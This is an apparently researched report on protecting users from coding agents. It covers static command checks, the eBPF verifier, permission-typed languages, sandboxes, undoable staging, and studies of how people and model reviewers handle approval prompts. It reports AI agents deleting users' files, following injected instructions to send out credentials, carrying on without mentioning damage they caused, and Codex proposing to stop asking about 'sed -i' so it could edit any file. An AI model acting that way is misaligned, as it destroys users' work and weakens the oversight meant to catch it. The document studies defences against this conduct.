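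A static checker can't tell whether a command fits the user's request, because it never receives the request. This limit is separate from Rice's theorem, and a faster computer or a cleverer algorithm wouldn't remove it. The harness could pass the request along, but comparing a request in ordinary English with a command takes a language model rather than a fixed set of rules. A static checker can use a substitute, such as a list of folders in which the user allows deletions. However, the user has to write the list before the task, and users seldom foresee everything an agent will need to do.

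General rules work well for the few directories that hardly anybody wants to delete. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it to undo an earlier error. Deleting a temporary backup would have been reasonable, so the agent's only mistake in this step was the target. If the command named the home directory, or a path that led there, a path rule could have blocked it without any information about the agent's aim. That rule wouldn't protect a folder of photos, and a general rule against deleting such folders would also block users who want to delete them.

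A check that lacks context can also block the right action. During the Mythic Society deletion, the agent noticed that files were disappearing and tried to stop the process. According to The CyberSec Guru, Claude Code's safety classifier blocked the attempt twice because it treated stopping the process as interference with the user's work. The deletion ran for about four minutes, until the user shut down the Linux system by hand. A static rule against stopping other programs would also have blocked the attempt, because the text of `kill 4312` is the same whether process 4312 is an overnight calculation or a runaway deletion.

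## Can a restricted language make static checks dependable?

Command checkers and code scanners mostly try to recognize dangerous commands or code, and let the rest through. The opposite approach is to accept only programs written in a form that a checker can analyze completely. In an extreme example, a language with only numbers and arithmetic, no program can delete a file because the language has no way to refer to one. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this approach, because the checker can reject any program whose safety it can't determine, although it will then reject some safe programs too.

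### How Linux checks code for its kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, uses this approach for eBPF, a framework that lets users run small programs inside the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. When an ordinary program reads the wrong part of memory, usually only that program crashes, but the same mistake in the kernel can crash the whole machine. A static analyzer called the verifier must therefore prove that an eBPF program is safe before the kernel runs it.

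A developer usually writes the program in C or Rust. A compiler translates it into bytecode, a series of simple instructions that work on 11 registers, each holding one 64-bit number. The verifier receives the bytecode and information about its data types. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) lists the properties the verifier enforces, including that a program must stay within its permitted memory, finish, release everything it has reserved and not leak the kernel's memory to users. Some rules are stricter than necessary because that makes them easy to check. For instance, two programs can freeze if each waits for a lock that the other holds, so the verifier forbids programs from holding two locks at once.

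The verifier first rejects programs with unreachable instructions or with loops that it can't show to end. It then simulates the program, without real data, along the paths it could take. This example, simplified from the kernel documentation's page *eBPF verifier*, reads two bytes from a network packet:

```c
if (data + 14 > data_end)
    return 0;
type = *(u16 *)(data + 12);
```

1. At the start, the verifier has recorded that `data` points to the beginning of the packet and `data_end` to its end, but not how long the packet is.
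2. The `if` could go either way, so the verifier follows both paths. On one of them the packet is too short and the program stops.
3. On the other path the packet must have at least 14 bytes, and the verifier records this.
4. The last line reads the 13th and 14th bytes, so the verifier accepts it.

Without the `if`, the verifier would reject the program, even if every packet on the network were long enough.

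For numbers, the verifier records the range of values each register could hold. If a register holds a value from 2 to 6 and the program adds 10, the new range is 12 to 16. If the range is 5 to 15 and the program tests whether the value is above 10, the range becomes 11 to 15 on one path and 5 to 10 on the other. The verifier also records which bits of a number are certain.

Each test can double the number of paths, so ten in a row can produce 1,024. The verifier abandons a path when it reaches an instruction in a state that an earlier, accepted check already covers. It also rejects any program that would require it to examine more than a set number of instructions. *SafeBPF* (2024) gives size limits of 4,096 instructions for programs from ordinary users and one million for those from privileged users.

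### Safe programs that the verifier refuses

Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 eBPF verifier rejections from developers' questions, bug reports and the kernel's tests. In 191 cases the program had a bug. In the other 44 (19%), the source code was correct. The compiler caused 18 of these 44 rejections, the developer's setup caused 14 and the verifier's limits caused 12. The sample contains only rejected programs, so it can't show what share of all safe programs the verifier rejects.

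In one of the compiler cases, a program found the relevant part of a packet in one of two ways, depending on the type of network address. It then checked the packet's length and read a value, all correctly. But the compiler merged the two branches, and the verifier no longer recognized the result as a pointer into the packet.

The verifier can also reject a safe program because of a path that can never run. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a register whose recorded range is 0 to 15, although its bits show that it is exactly 15. When the program tested whether the value was 10 or less, an older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it followed the impossible branch. On that branch it computed a lower bound of 15 and an upper bound of 10. It then treated the value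 as completely unknown, which could make harmless code look unsafe.

Errors of this type persisted in the kernel for more than three years. In one incident, the kernel refused valid networking programs after a machine restarted, and a whole cluster of servers lost its connections. Refusing a program therefore isn't always safe, because other systems may depend on it. Vishwanathan and colleagues' remedy detects the contradiction and abandons the path, which takes 1.48% more time on average.

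A refusal also has to be understandable so that a developer or an agent can respond to it. Zheng and colleagues found that one of the verifier's messages had nine different causes. In their test, the best of three models fixed 28 of 75 rejected programs in one attempt using the verifier's log, and 38 with a clearer report of where the proof had failed. The models were much weaker than the best of late 2026, so newer ones may need less help.

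### WebAssembly and proof-carrying code

WebAssembly is a compact code format that web browsers can run. Before the code runs, a validator checks that every instruction receives values of the right type and that jumps lead only to permitted places. It doesn't require loops to end, and it leaves memory limits to run-time checks. The validator can therefore accept almost anything a compiler produces, but it guarantees much less than the eBPF verifier does.

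In proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1997, the supplier of a program attaches a formal proof that it obeys the receiver's safety rules. The receiver only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. The receiver doesn't have to trust the supplier, because a false proof fails the check. Sun (2025) proposed something similar for eBPF in *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. When the verifier's ranges are too imprecise to accept a program, software outside the kernel would look for a proof, and the kernel would check it.

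### A permitted subset of Python

Most developers don't want their agents to write eBPF bytecode. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) restricts ordinary Python instead. It parses a model's program into a syntax tree and checks it against a user-configured list of permitted statement types, functions and libraries. It then runs the program one statement at a time, with limits on running time, loops and calls to outside tools. If it blocks something, another model explains why so that the first can try again.

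For their main test, Shinde and colleagues used 164 short Python exercises from HumanEval as safe samples. They then had a model add dangerous code to the exercises, such as an endless loop or an instruction to run downloaded text. People removed the faulty results, which left 470 unsafe samples.

| Check | Unsafe samples blocked | Safe samples allowed |
|---|---|---|
| STELP | 100% | 98.1% |
| Code Shield | 68% | 93% |

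The near-perfect score is due largely to the test's design. The researchers wrote the configuration by hand as the smallest set of permissions that would let the safe samples run, then tested it on those same samples. The configuration permits about 25 built-in functions and eight libraries, and none of the listed functions can open a file. STELP blocked 311 of the 470 unsafe samples because they called a function that wasn't permitted. If a developer added Python's `open` so that an agent could read project files, the function list alone would no longer stop a program from opening the system's list of user accounts.

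The comparison also puts Code Shield at a disadvantage. Shinde and colleagues acknowledge that it supports only two of the 12 types of weakness in the test. A filter for insecure code wouldn't normally look for several of the others, such as endless loops and deadlocks.

In a separate test, STELP gave the correct output for all 361 programs, which the researchers had chosen because they fitted the configuration. The result shows that STELP runs permitted programs correctly, but the test did not measure how many useful programs it would reject.

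STELP is only partly a static check. Of the 470 blocks, 60 came from time limits, limits on nested function calls, or errors such as a division by zero, all of which appear only when the program runs. STELP may also start running a program that contains a forbidden function. In one of the paper's examples, it runs a program that uses two permitted tools and blocks the program only at a later line that tries to open a network connection. By then, a permitted tool could already have changed a database.

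### Languages whose types track permissions

In many programming languages, each value has a type, such as "number" or "text", and the compiler rejects a program that uses a value of the wrong type. In some languages, types also limit what a program may do. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) had agents write Haskell, where the type of a piece of code shows whether it can read files, use the network or have any other effect. Their system, Elba, checks the types of each program before running it. If the check fails, the agent receives the error and tries again.

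One example is an agent that compiles bibliographies and may use only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that adds an entry to the file accepts only values of type `Trusted Bib`, which the agent can get only by fetching them from DBLP. A program that makes up an entry, or writes to the file in some other way, fails the type check. Over 100 tasks, none of Elba's 925 citations had an invented author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

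Zhou and colleagues also tested protection against prompt injection, using simulated office tasks in the messaging service Slack. The models resisted the benchmark's standard attacks even without protection, so the researchers simulated a worst case in which part of the agent follows any instructions the attacker has planted. The policy lowered the agent's permissions whenever the agent read untrusted data. Each percentage in the table comes from 735 runs.

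| Model | Attacks resisted, no policy | Attacks resisted, with policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 57.8% | 100% | 71.2% | 47.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62.6% | 100% | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 84.5% | 100% | 75.9% | 46.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 73.5% | 100% | 67.2% | 40.0% |

The policy stopped every attack but lowered the task completion rate by 23 to 33 percentage points. Some of this loss is hard to avoid, because a legitimate task can move data in the same way as an attack. For example, a user might ask the agent to read a web page and then message a colleague about it. CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks data through a restricted form of Python, completed about half as many tasks as Elba when both enforced their policies.

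The type check guarantees that the agent's program uses only operations that enforce the policy. In the Slack test, however, those operations compare permissions while the program runs, so they may detect a violation only after earlier steps have taken effect.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that moves more of the checking to the compiler. Agents write Scala with an experimental feature that records in each type which permissions a piece of code can use. Secret files arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`, and the agent can apply a function to the contents only if the function's type shows that it uses no permissions. The compiler accepts a function that counts the words in a secret report, and the count stays inside the wrapper. If a function would send the report over the network, the compiler rejects it before any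 of it runs.

The researchers tested this with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax's M2.5 on a project with a folder of secrets, in 131 trials per model. Some trials contained injected instructions, and in others the user asked for the secrets outright. With the wrapper, neither model revealed a secret. Without it, Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in two trials and M2.5 in 11.

TACIT had little effect on ordinary performance. On simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with typed Scala than with normal tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five issues that could be due to chance. These tests measured the effect of writing typed programs, whereas the large losses in the Slack test came mostly from a strict policy on untrusted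 data.

Types can also constrain the order of actions. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a language for the program that surrounds an agent. A developer can require a request for approval before any request to change the project, even if one agent passes the work to another. The compiler checks whether every possible sequence of requests follows the rule. If it can't show that they all do, it adds a monitor that rejects violations at run time. This can prevent some of the harm that a checker misses when it judges each command alone, but only for actions that go through the language.

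### Why a coding agent still needs a shell

An airline's customer-service agent needs only a few operations, such as finding a flight or cancelling a booking. Odersky and colleagues wrote about 1,000 lines of Scala that all their agents share, and a few hundred more for each of the two customer-service settings. A company could reasonably write and review that much code for an agent that does the same job every day.

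A coding agent may need hundreds of Linux commands, as well as the project's own build scripts, so its list of operations has no obvious end. Almost none of this software is written in a language that tracks permissions. A developer could give the agent a typed operation called `runTests`, but the type would show only that the agent may run the tests, not what the test script does.

Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that once the agent starts an outside program, the only guarantee left is what the list of permitted commands provides, and they recommend adding a sandbox. Their agent's good result on SWE-bench Lite shows that a model can work through a typed interface, but because the agent had access to shell operations, the result is not evidence that the types controlled what the project's own tools did.

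A restricted language could still protect a few important operations within general development. For example, an agent could use an ordinary shell for editing and testing, but reach the live database only through typed functions that can read records but not delete them. This works only if the shell can't reach the database another way, such as by using a password from a settings file.

### Only the specified property

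A program can pass a perfect check and still do something the user didn't want. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* gives an example program that discards all incoming UDP traffic, a common type of network traffic. The verifier accepts the program because it can't harm the kernel, and the verifier has no rule about which traffic the owner wants to keep. On a machine that relies on UDP to look up website addresses, the program could cut off most of the internet.

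The same is true of the typed languages. Elba can guarantee that a citation came from DBLP, but not that the cited paper is relevant. TACIT can stop an agent from sending out a secret report, but the agent's summary of the report may be wrong. TACIT's guarantee also excludes leaks through indirect signals, such as how long a calculation takes. The example rule in ETAS requires the agent to request approval before it changes the project, but not to receive it, so the developer has to write a separate test for the answer.

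Each guarantee also depends on the software that enforces it. In TACIT, programmers can mark a library as safe without the compiler proving that it is, and a mistake there could undo the protection for every agent that uses the library.

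## What does a sandbox stop that a static check does not?

A restricted language can't limit what an ordinary program does once an agent starts it. A sandbox can, because a program can't delete a file or contact a website by itself. It has to send the kernel a request, known as a system call, and a sandbox makes the kernel refuse some of these requests, whether they come from `rm`, a Python script or a compiled program that no analyzer can read.

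Suppose an agent runs `python3 cleanup.py`, and a mistake in the script makes it delete the user's home folder instead of a temporary one:

1. The harness starts Python in a sandbox that allows writing only in the project folder.
2. The script tries to delete `thesis.txt` in the home folder, which sends a system call to the kernel.
3. The kernel finds that the file is outside the project and returns an error.
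4. The script may crash, but the thesis is still there.

A command checker would have had to open the script and work out which folder it would delete. By step 3, Python has filled in every variable and the kernel follows any links to the real file, so the sandbox can use facts that a static check often lacks. The sandbox's limits also cover any program the script starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the Codex documentation, gives `git`, package managers and test runners as examples.

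On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both limit access to files with bubblewrap, a program that gives a command its own view of the disk. Some folders in that view are read-only or missing. On macOS, both tools use Apple's built-in Seatbelt framework.

Linux can also block whole types of system call, whichever file they involve, through a feature called seccomp. Claude Code can use it to stop a command from contacting other programs on the same computer. Those programs run outside the sandbox, so they could otherwise do things for the command that the sandbox forbids.

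On Linux, Claude Code gives a sandboxed command no direct network connection. The command can reach only a proxy, a go-between program outside the sandbox that checks each requested server's name against a list of permitted ones.

### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Developers can also put the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine. The options differ mainly in how much the agent's programs share with the host, the computer they run on. The last column gives the set-up effort according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*.

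| | Kernel | Files | Set-up effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Shared with the host | The host's own files, with limits | Minimal on macOS, low on Linux |
| Container | Shared with the host | A separate set, plus any folders the user adds | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | Its own | A separate disk, plus any folders the user adds | High |

Because a container shares the host's kernel, a flaw in that kernel could let a program escape. A program in a virtual machine would also have to get past the software that runs the virtual machine. But if the agent is supposed to edit a project, the user has to make the project writable, and then neither a container nor a virtual machine stops the agent from deleting it by mistake.

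Anthropic chooses between these designs partly based on who will use the product. The company's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Code can ask its users about exceptions because most of them are developers who can read a shell command. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, instead runs its code in a virtual machine because Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to judge such commands. Some business customers disliked that the stronger isolation also kept their security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine.

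### Default limits in Claude Code and Codex

The two agents have similar limits but different defaults, according to the documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*:

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | No | Yes |
| Where can commands write? | The project folder and a temporary folder | The project folder and temporary folders |
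| Which servers can they reach? | None until someone approves them | None |
| Can they change the project's `.git` folder? | Yes, except its settings and hooks | No |

The `.git` folder holds the project's saved history. Codex protects the whole folder, so users can restore committed files after an accident, but any command that writes to the history has to run outside the sandbox.

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the entire computer by default, including files that hold passwords and keys. Users can block access to particular files, or have the sandbox give commands a placeholder for a key. A proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key when a request goes to an approved server, so the command never has the key.

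Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's own file-editing tools or the user's hooks. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. A company can turn off both the default of running without a sandbox and the option to rerun failed commands outside it.

### Four actions

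Researchers almost never test isolation and access control against each other on a shared benchmark, according to Rashidi. Their designs still show how a command checker and a sandbox would handle four kinds of accident:

| Action | Command checker | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a folder of photos outside the project | Can stop a plain `rm`, but may miss the same deletion in a script | Stops both |
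| Delete the project itself | Stops it only if a rule covers deletions inside the project | Allows it |
| Send a secret key to an unknown address | Can stop a command that names the key file, but may miss a script | Blocks the connection or asks first |
| Delete records at a permitted service, with a valid login | Can stop a command whose wording it recognizes | Allows it |

The sandbox handles the photos and the secret key better than a static check because it limits a command's effects without having to interpret the command. Anthropic notes that the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

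A sandbox does not stop an agent from deleting the project, because the agent needs permission to write there. A command checker's rule against such deletions would also block routine cleanups, and CARE's path score treats the project folder as harmless.

A network limit can stop an agent from sending out a secret key, whatever the reason for sending it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and the agent sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Blocking unknown addresses would have helped, but checking the action against the user's request would not, because the request came from the user. Anything the agent reads still goes into its prompt, so a sandbox doesn't keep a secret from the company that provides the model.

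A sandbox has the most difficulty preventing misuse of a service it permits. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks only the server's name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish reading a record from deleting every record. Anthropic learned from an outside report that data could leave Claude Cowork through an approved address even though the sandbox was working as designed. The company concluded that approving an address means approving everything a program can do there.

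Limiting an agent's credentials can help. An agent with a read-only database login can't delete records, whatever command it runs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a proxy that holds the real GitHub credential for the web version of Claude Code. The proxy adds the credential to a `git push` only after checking details such as whether the push goes to the expected branch.

Neither a command checker nor a sandbox can detect whether the user wanted an effect that it permits. A sandbox also doesn't stop an agent from writing insecure code that a company later ships, because it lets the agent write code in the project. The shipped code then runs on the company's server, outside the agent's sandbox, so the sandbox can't contain the damage from a flaw.

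Sandboxes can fail too. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on escapes that researchers demonstrated in leading coding agents.

### What a sandbox costs

The main drawback of sandboxing is that some legitimate tools stop working. In Claude Code's sandbox, `docker` doesn't run, most database programs can't connect, and on macOS `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform` may fail when they check a server's identity. Users can list such programs as exceptions, but those then run with the user's full access. If an exception covers a script that the agent can edit, the agent can use the script to run any code with that access. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

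These restrictions may also stop agents from completing tasks. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under strict security policies, on tasks known to be solvable under those policies. Agents succeeded in 66.2% of the runs in which the policy blocked nothing and 46.7% of those with at least one blocked action. The blocks didn't necessarily cause the failures, since harder tasks may lead to both blocks and failures. A small number of tasks accounted for most of the blocked actions, and most tasks had few or none.

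A sandbox adds little delay to most work. *Airlock* (2026) measured its own sandbox on 12 tasks with the agent OpenClaw. The average task took 91.4 seconds with the sandbox and 85.7 without it, an increase of 7%. Individual tool calls on the same machine took 23% longer, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model.

Starting a new sandbox can take longer, especially if it needs many software packages. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) cut this delay 3- to 22-fold by preparing several small snapshots, each with the packages that a certain kind of program is likely to need.

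A sandbox also lets the harness interrupt the user less often. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, and Cursor says its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Both companies are describing their own products, and they count different things. The figures don't show how many accidents the sandboxes prevented.

### What went wrong in 290 reports

The best evidence on those accidents comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, first released in April 2026). "YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without approval prompts. The paper collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files. Most came from GitHub. The reports cover 13 harnesses, including Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61).

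Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing any harm. Among the 207 cases of harm or attack, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

The agent reached outside its project in only 42% of the cases. The rest happened inside the project, where a sandbox normally lets an agent write, so confining every agent to its project would not have prevented most of the cases.

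Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled the full set, and the researchers reviewed its work. Many reports had several causes, so the counts overlap:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| An existing safeguard failed | 147 |
| The model took a wrong action | 130 |
| A fixed policy was too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| The user had approved everything in advance | 80 |
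| The model didn't follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| The approval prompt didn't show what the command would do | 31 |
| The model followed an attacker's instructions | 21 |

In 77 of the 147 safeguard failures, the harness's restrictions on its built-in file tools didn't apply to shell commands. Another 52 involved filters that judged a command by its text. Sandboxes contributed to 41, some because they blocked ordinary work such as builds and tests, and others because they left important files exposed.

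Strict policies caused harm indirectly. One Cursor user turned off protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

In 68% of the cases where the agents' reaction to the damage was known, they carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Users usually noticed the damage at once, but in 10% of cases they found out only later.

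These figures can't show how often accidents happen, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. People are also more likely to report a dramatic loss than a command that a sandbox stopped, so the collection probably makes existing safeguards look worse than they are.

### Staging changes and undoing them

Zhong and colleagues' remedy is to let the agent make changes that the user can still undo. Their system, YoloFS, is a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files. It sits between the agent's commands and the real disk. In one of their tests, a program that was supposed to check code for errors also deleted source files:

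1. The agent ran the program through YoloFS, which showed it the same files as the real disk.
2. The program deleted two files. YoloFS marked them as deleted in the agent's view but left the originals alone.
3. YoloFS took a snapshot, a record of the files at that moment, and gave the agent a list of what the command had changed.
4. The agent, Claude Code, concluded that a program of this kind shouldn't delete files, and returned to the earlier snapshot.

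Staging holds an agent's changes back from the real disk until the user approves them. At the end of a session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either applies or discards them. The agent can't make this decision.

Staging can't undo a secret being read, so YoloFS can pause a program that tries to open a sensitive file and ask the user for permission. The user sees which file it is, and their answer applies to every command that touches it. An answer about a command is harder to reuse. For example, Codex once wrapped a simple text replacement in a longer script, then offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which would have let it edit any file with that command.

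Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but they were still only staged. In one of these, a script copied a program's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this to be part of deployment.

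Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. Codex asked to leave its sandbox in all 11, but its questions showed only the command, not the damage the command would do.

The test projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to spot. In a large project, a build may change thousands of files, and one wrong deletion could go unnoticed. The researchers also didn't test whether people would catch the three mistakes that the agent accepted. A user who approves a long list of changes without reading it closely could apply such mistakes to the real disk.

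Claude Code completed 99% of 112 simple file tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. The average number of questions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4 with YoloFS. Codex also averaged 0.4 questions, but it made more tool calls because it often tried a command in the sandbox, failed, and ran it again outside.

YoloFS read and wrote large files about as fast as an ordinary Linux disk. In a test that involved building the Linux kernel, it added only 3.5 seconds, the time it took to apply more than 100,000 changed files at the end.

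Other systems can also return files to an earlier state. Rashidi's survey includes DeltaBox, which saves and restores an agent's environment in less than 10 milliseconds by storing only what has changed. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses a snapshot to decide whether to approve a command, first running it in a sandbox and recording what it does. This takes about half a second for an approved command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. Static CARE takes less than a millisecond, but it predicts the effects from the command's text.

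### How accurate a check must be when mistakes are reversible

If a developer can undo a mistake cheaply, missing one matters less, so a check can block fewer commands. Suppose a command has a probability *p* of doing harm. If it does, the loss is *L*, and blocking it when it is harmless costs *C*. Blocking is worthwhile when the expected loss from running the command exceeds the expected cost of blocking it:

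*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a false block wastes one minute and a bad deletion destroys eight hours (480 minutes) of work, a check should block any command with more than a 1 in 481 chance of harm, about 0.2%. If restoring the files from a snapshot takes five minutes, the threshold rises to 1 in 6, about 17%.

A mistake can be undone only if somebody notices it before the snapshot is gone. If one mistake in ten is noticed too late, the average loss is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 480 = 52.5 minutes. The table also shows the total loss if a checker misses 24 dangerous commands, which is how many CARE would miss in 10,000 commands if 1% were dangerous. All the times are invented.

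| | Average loss per mistake | Block if the chance of harm exceeds | Loss from 24 missed commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way to undo | 8 hours | 0.2% | 192 hours |
| Snapshot, every mistake noticed | 5 minutes | 17% | 2 hours |
| Snapshot, one in ten noticed too late | 52.5 minutes | 1.9% | 21 hours |

With snapshots, the same checker leaves far less damage, and its designer could make it less strict to reduce false alarms. But if a tenth of the mistakes go unnoticed for too long, the remaining loss is about ten times as large, so the developer also needs a clear list of what has changed.

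Claude Code's auto mode already applies this reasoning. It lets the agent's file tools edit the project without sending each edit to the model reviewer because, according to Anthropic, the developer can review the changes through version control. But version control protects less than YoloFS does. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git doesn't track files outside the project or files the developer has told it to ignore, which often include credentials. An agent might also delete the Git history along with the project.

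A local snapshot cannot undo a password leak or restore records that a remote service has permanently deleted. For such actions, the threshold in the example stays at 0.2% or lower. A developer with snapshots can therefore relax the rules for local files but should keep strict checks on commands that send data or change a remote service.

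## Do static checks do better than a person or a second model?

When a snapshot can't undo the damage, a static check, a person or a model reviewer has to judge a command before it runs. At first, Claude Code asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of these prompts.

That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests they read plans more critically than single commands, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

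About 62% of users have at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Almost half of the terminal version's users have written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript program, which could do almost anything.

### One dangerous command among many

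To compare people with its model reviewer, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and Anthropic recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. The model reviewer then judged the same commands.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
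|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the reviewer blocked 89%. Adding a person's decision to the reviewer's would have stopped only six more commands.

People also blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different testers rather than following one person over time. Those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

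Anthropic was evaluating its own product and published the results when it announced that the reviewer would become the default. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have checked commands less carefully than a developer would on a real project. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The commands were all clearly dangerous, so the study doesn't show how well the testers or the reviewer handle doubtful ones. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

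Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the model reviewer. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the kind of work.

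### How developers handle approval prompts

Developers' own accounts also suggest that they often approve actions without much thought, even when they review code carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

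Developers checked actions that reached the internet or outside tools the least, and 36% often approved them without a close look. Even for reading passwords and other sensitive files, the share was 21%. Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to check actions less, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that these developers used more safeguards to compensate.

Developers who were aware of the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and face more prompts. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not apply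 to developers in general.

Some developers check certain permission requests more closely than others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Most (77%) looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% looked harder at requests they hadn't expected. Two-thirds were less likely to approve an action that didn't fit the task, a judgement that a static check can't make.

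A third of them also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approving requests defeated the purpose of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said they almost gave up reviewing an agent's work when a deadline was three hours away.

A person who reads every prompt can still lack the information to judge it, since a command such as `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what its script will do. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files.

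### Approving more code with fewer comments

People's scrutiny of agents' code may also decline over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by agents in public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. When they divided each person's reviews into ten stages, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first stage to the last.

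Reviewers may have approved more changes and commented less because the agents improved during those seven months in 2025. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly, so they can't rule this out. They did find that the size of the proposed changes stayed about the same, and that approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. Reviewers who became much more approving also cut their comments the most. The researchers think habit explains this better than justified trust, but reviewers would also comment less if there were fewer mistakes.

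### Do people agree on what is risky?

Even attentive people can disagree about how to handle a command. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), three reviewers sorted 125 agent actions, many of them chosen because they are hard to judge, into those that are safe, those that need approval and those that the guard should block. The reviewers' agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

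However, a language model played all three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called only 45 safe. Since the personas were meant to differ in their tolerance for risk, this gap is poor evidence of how much human reviewers would disagree.

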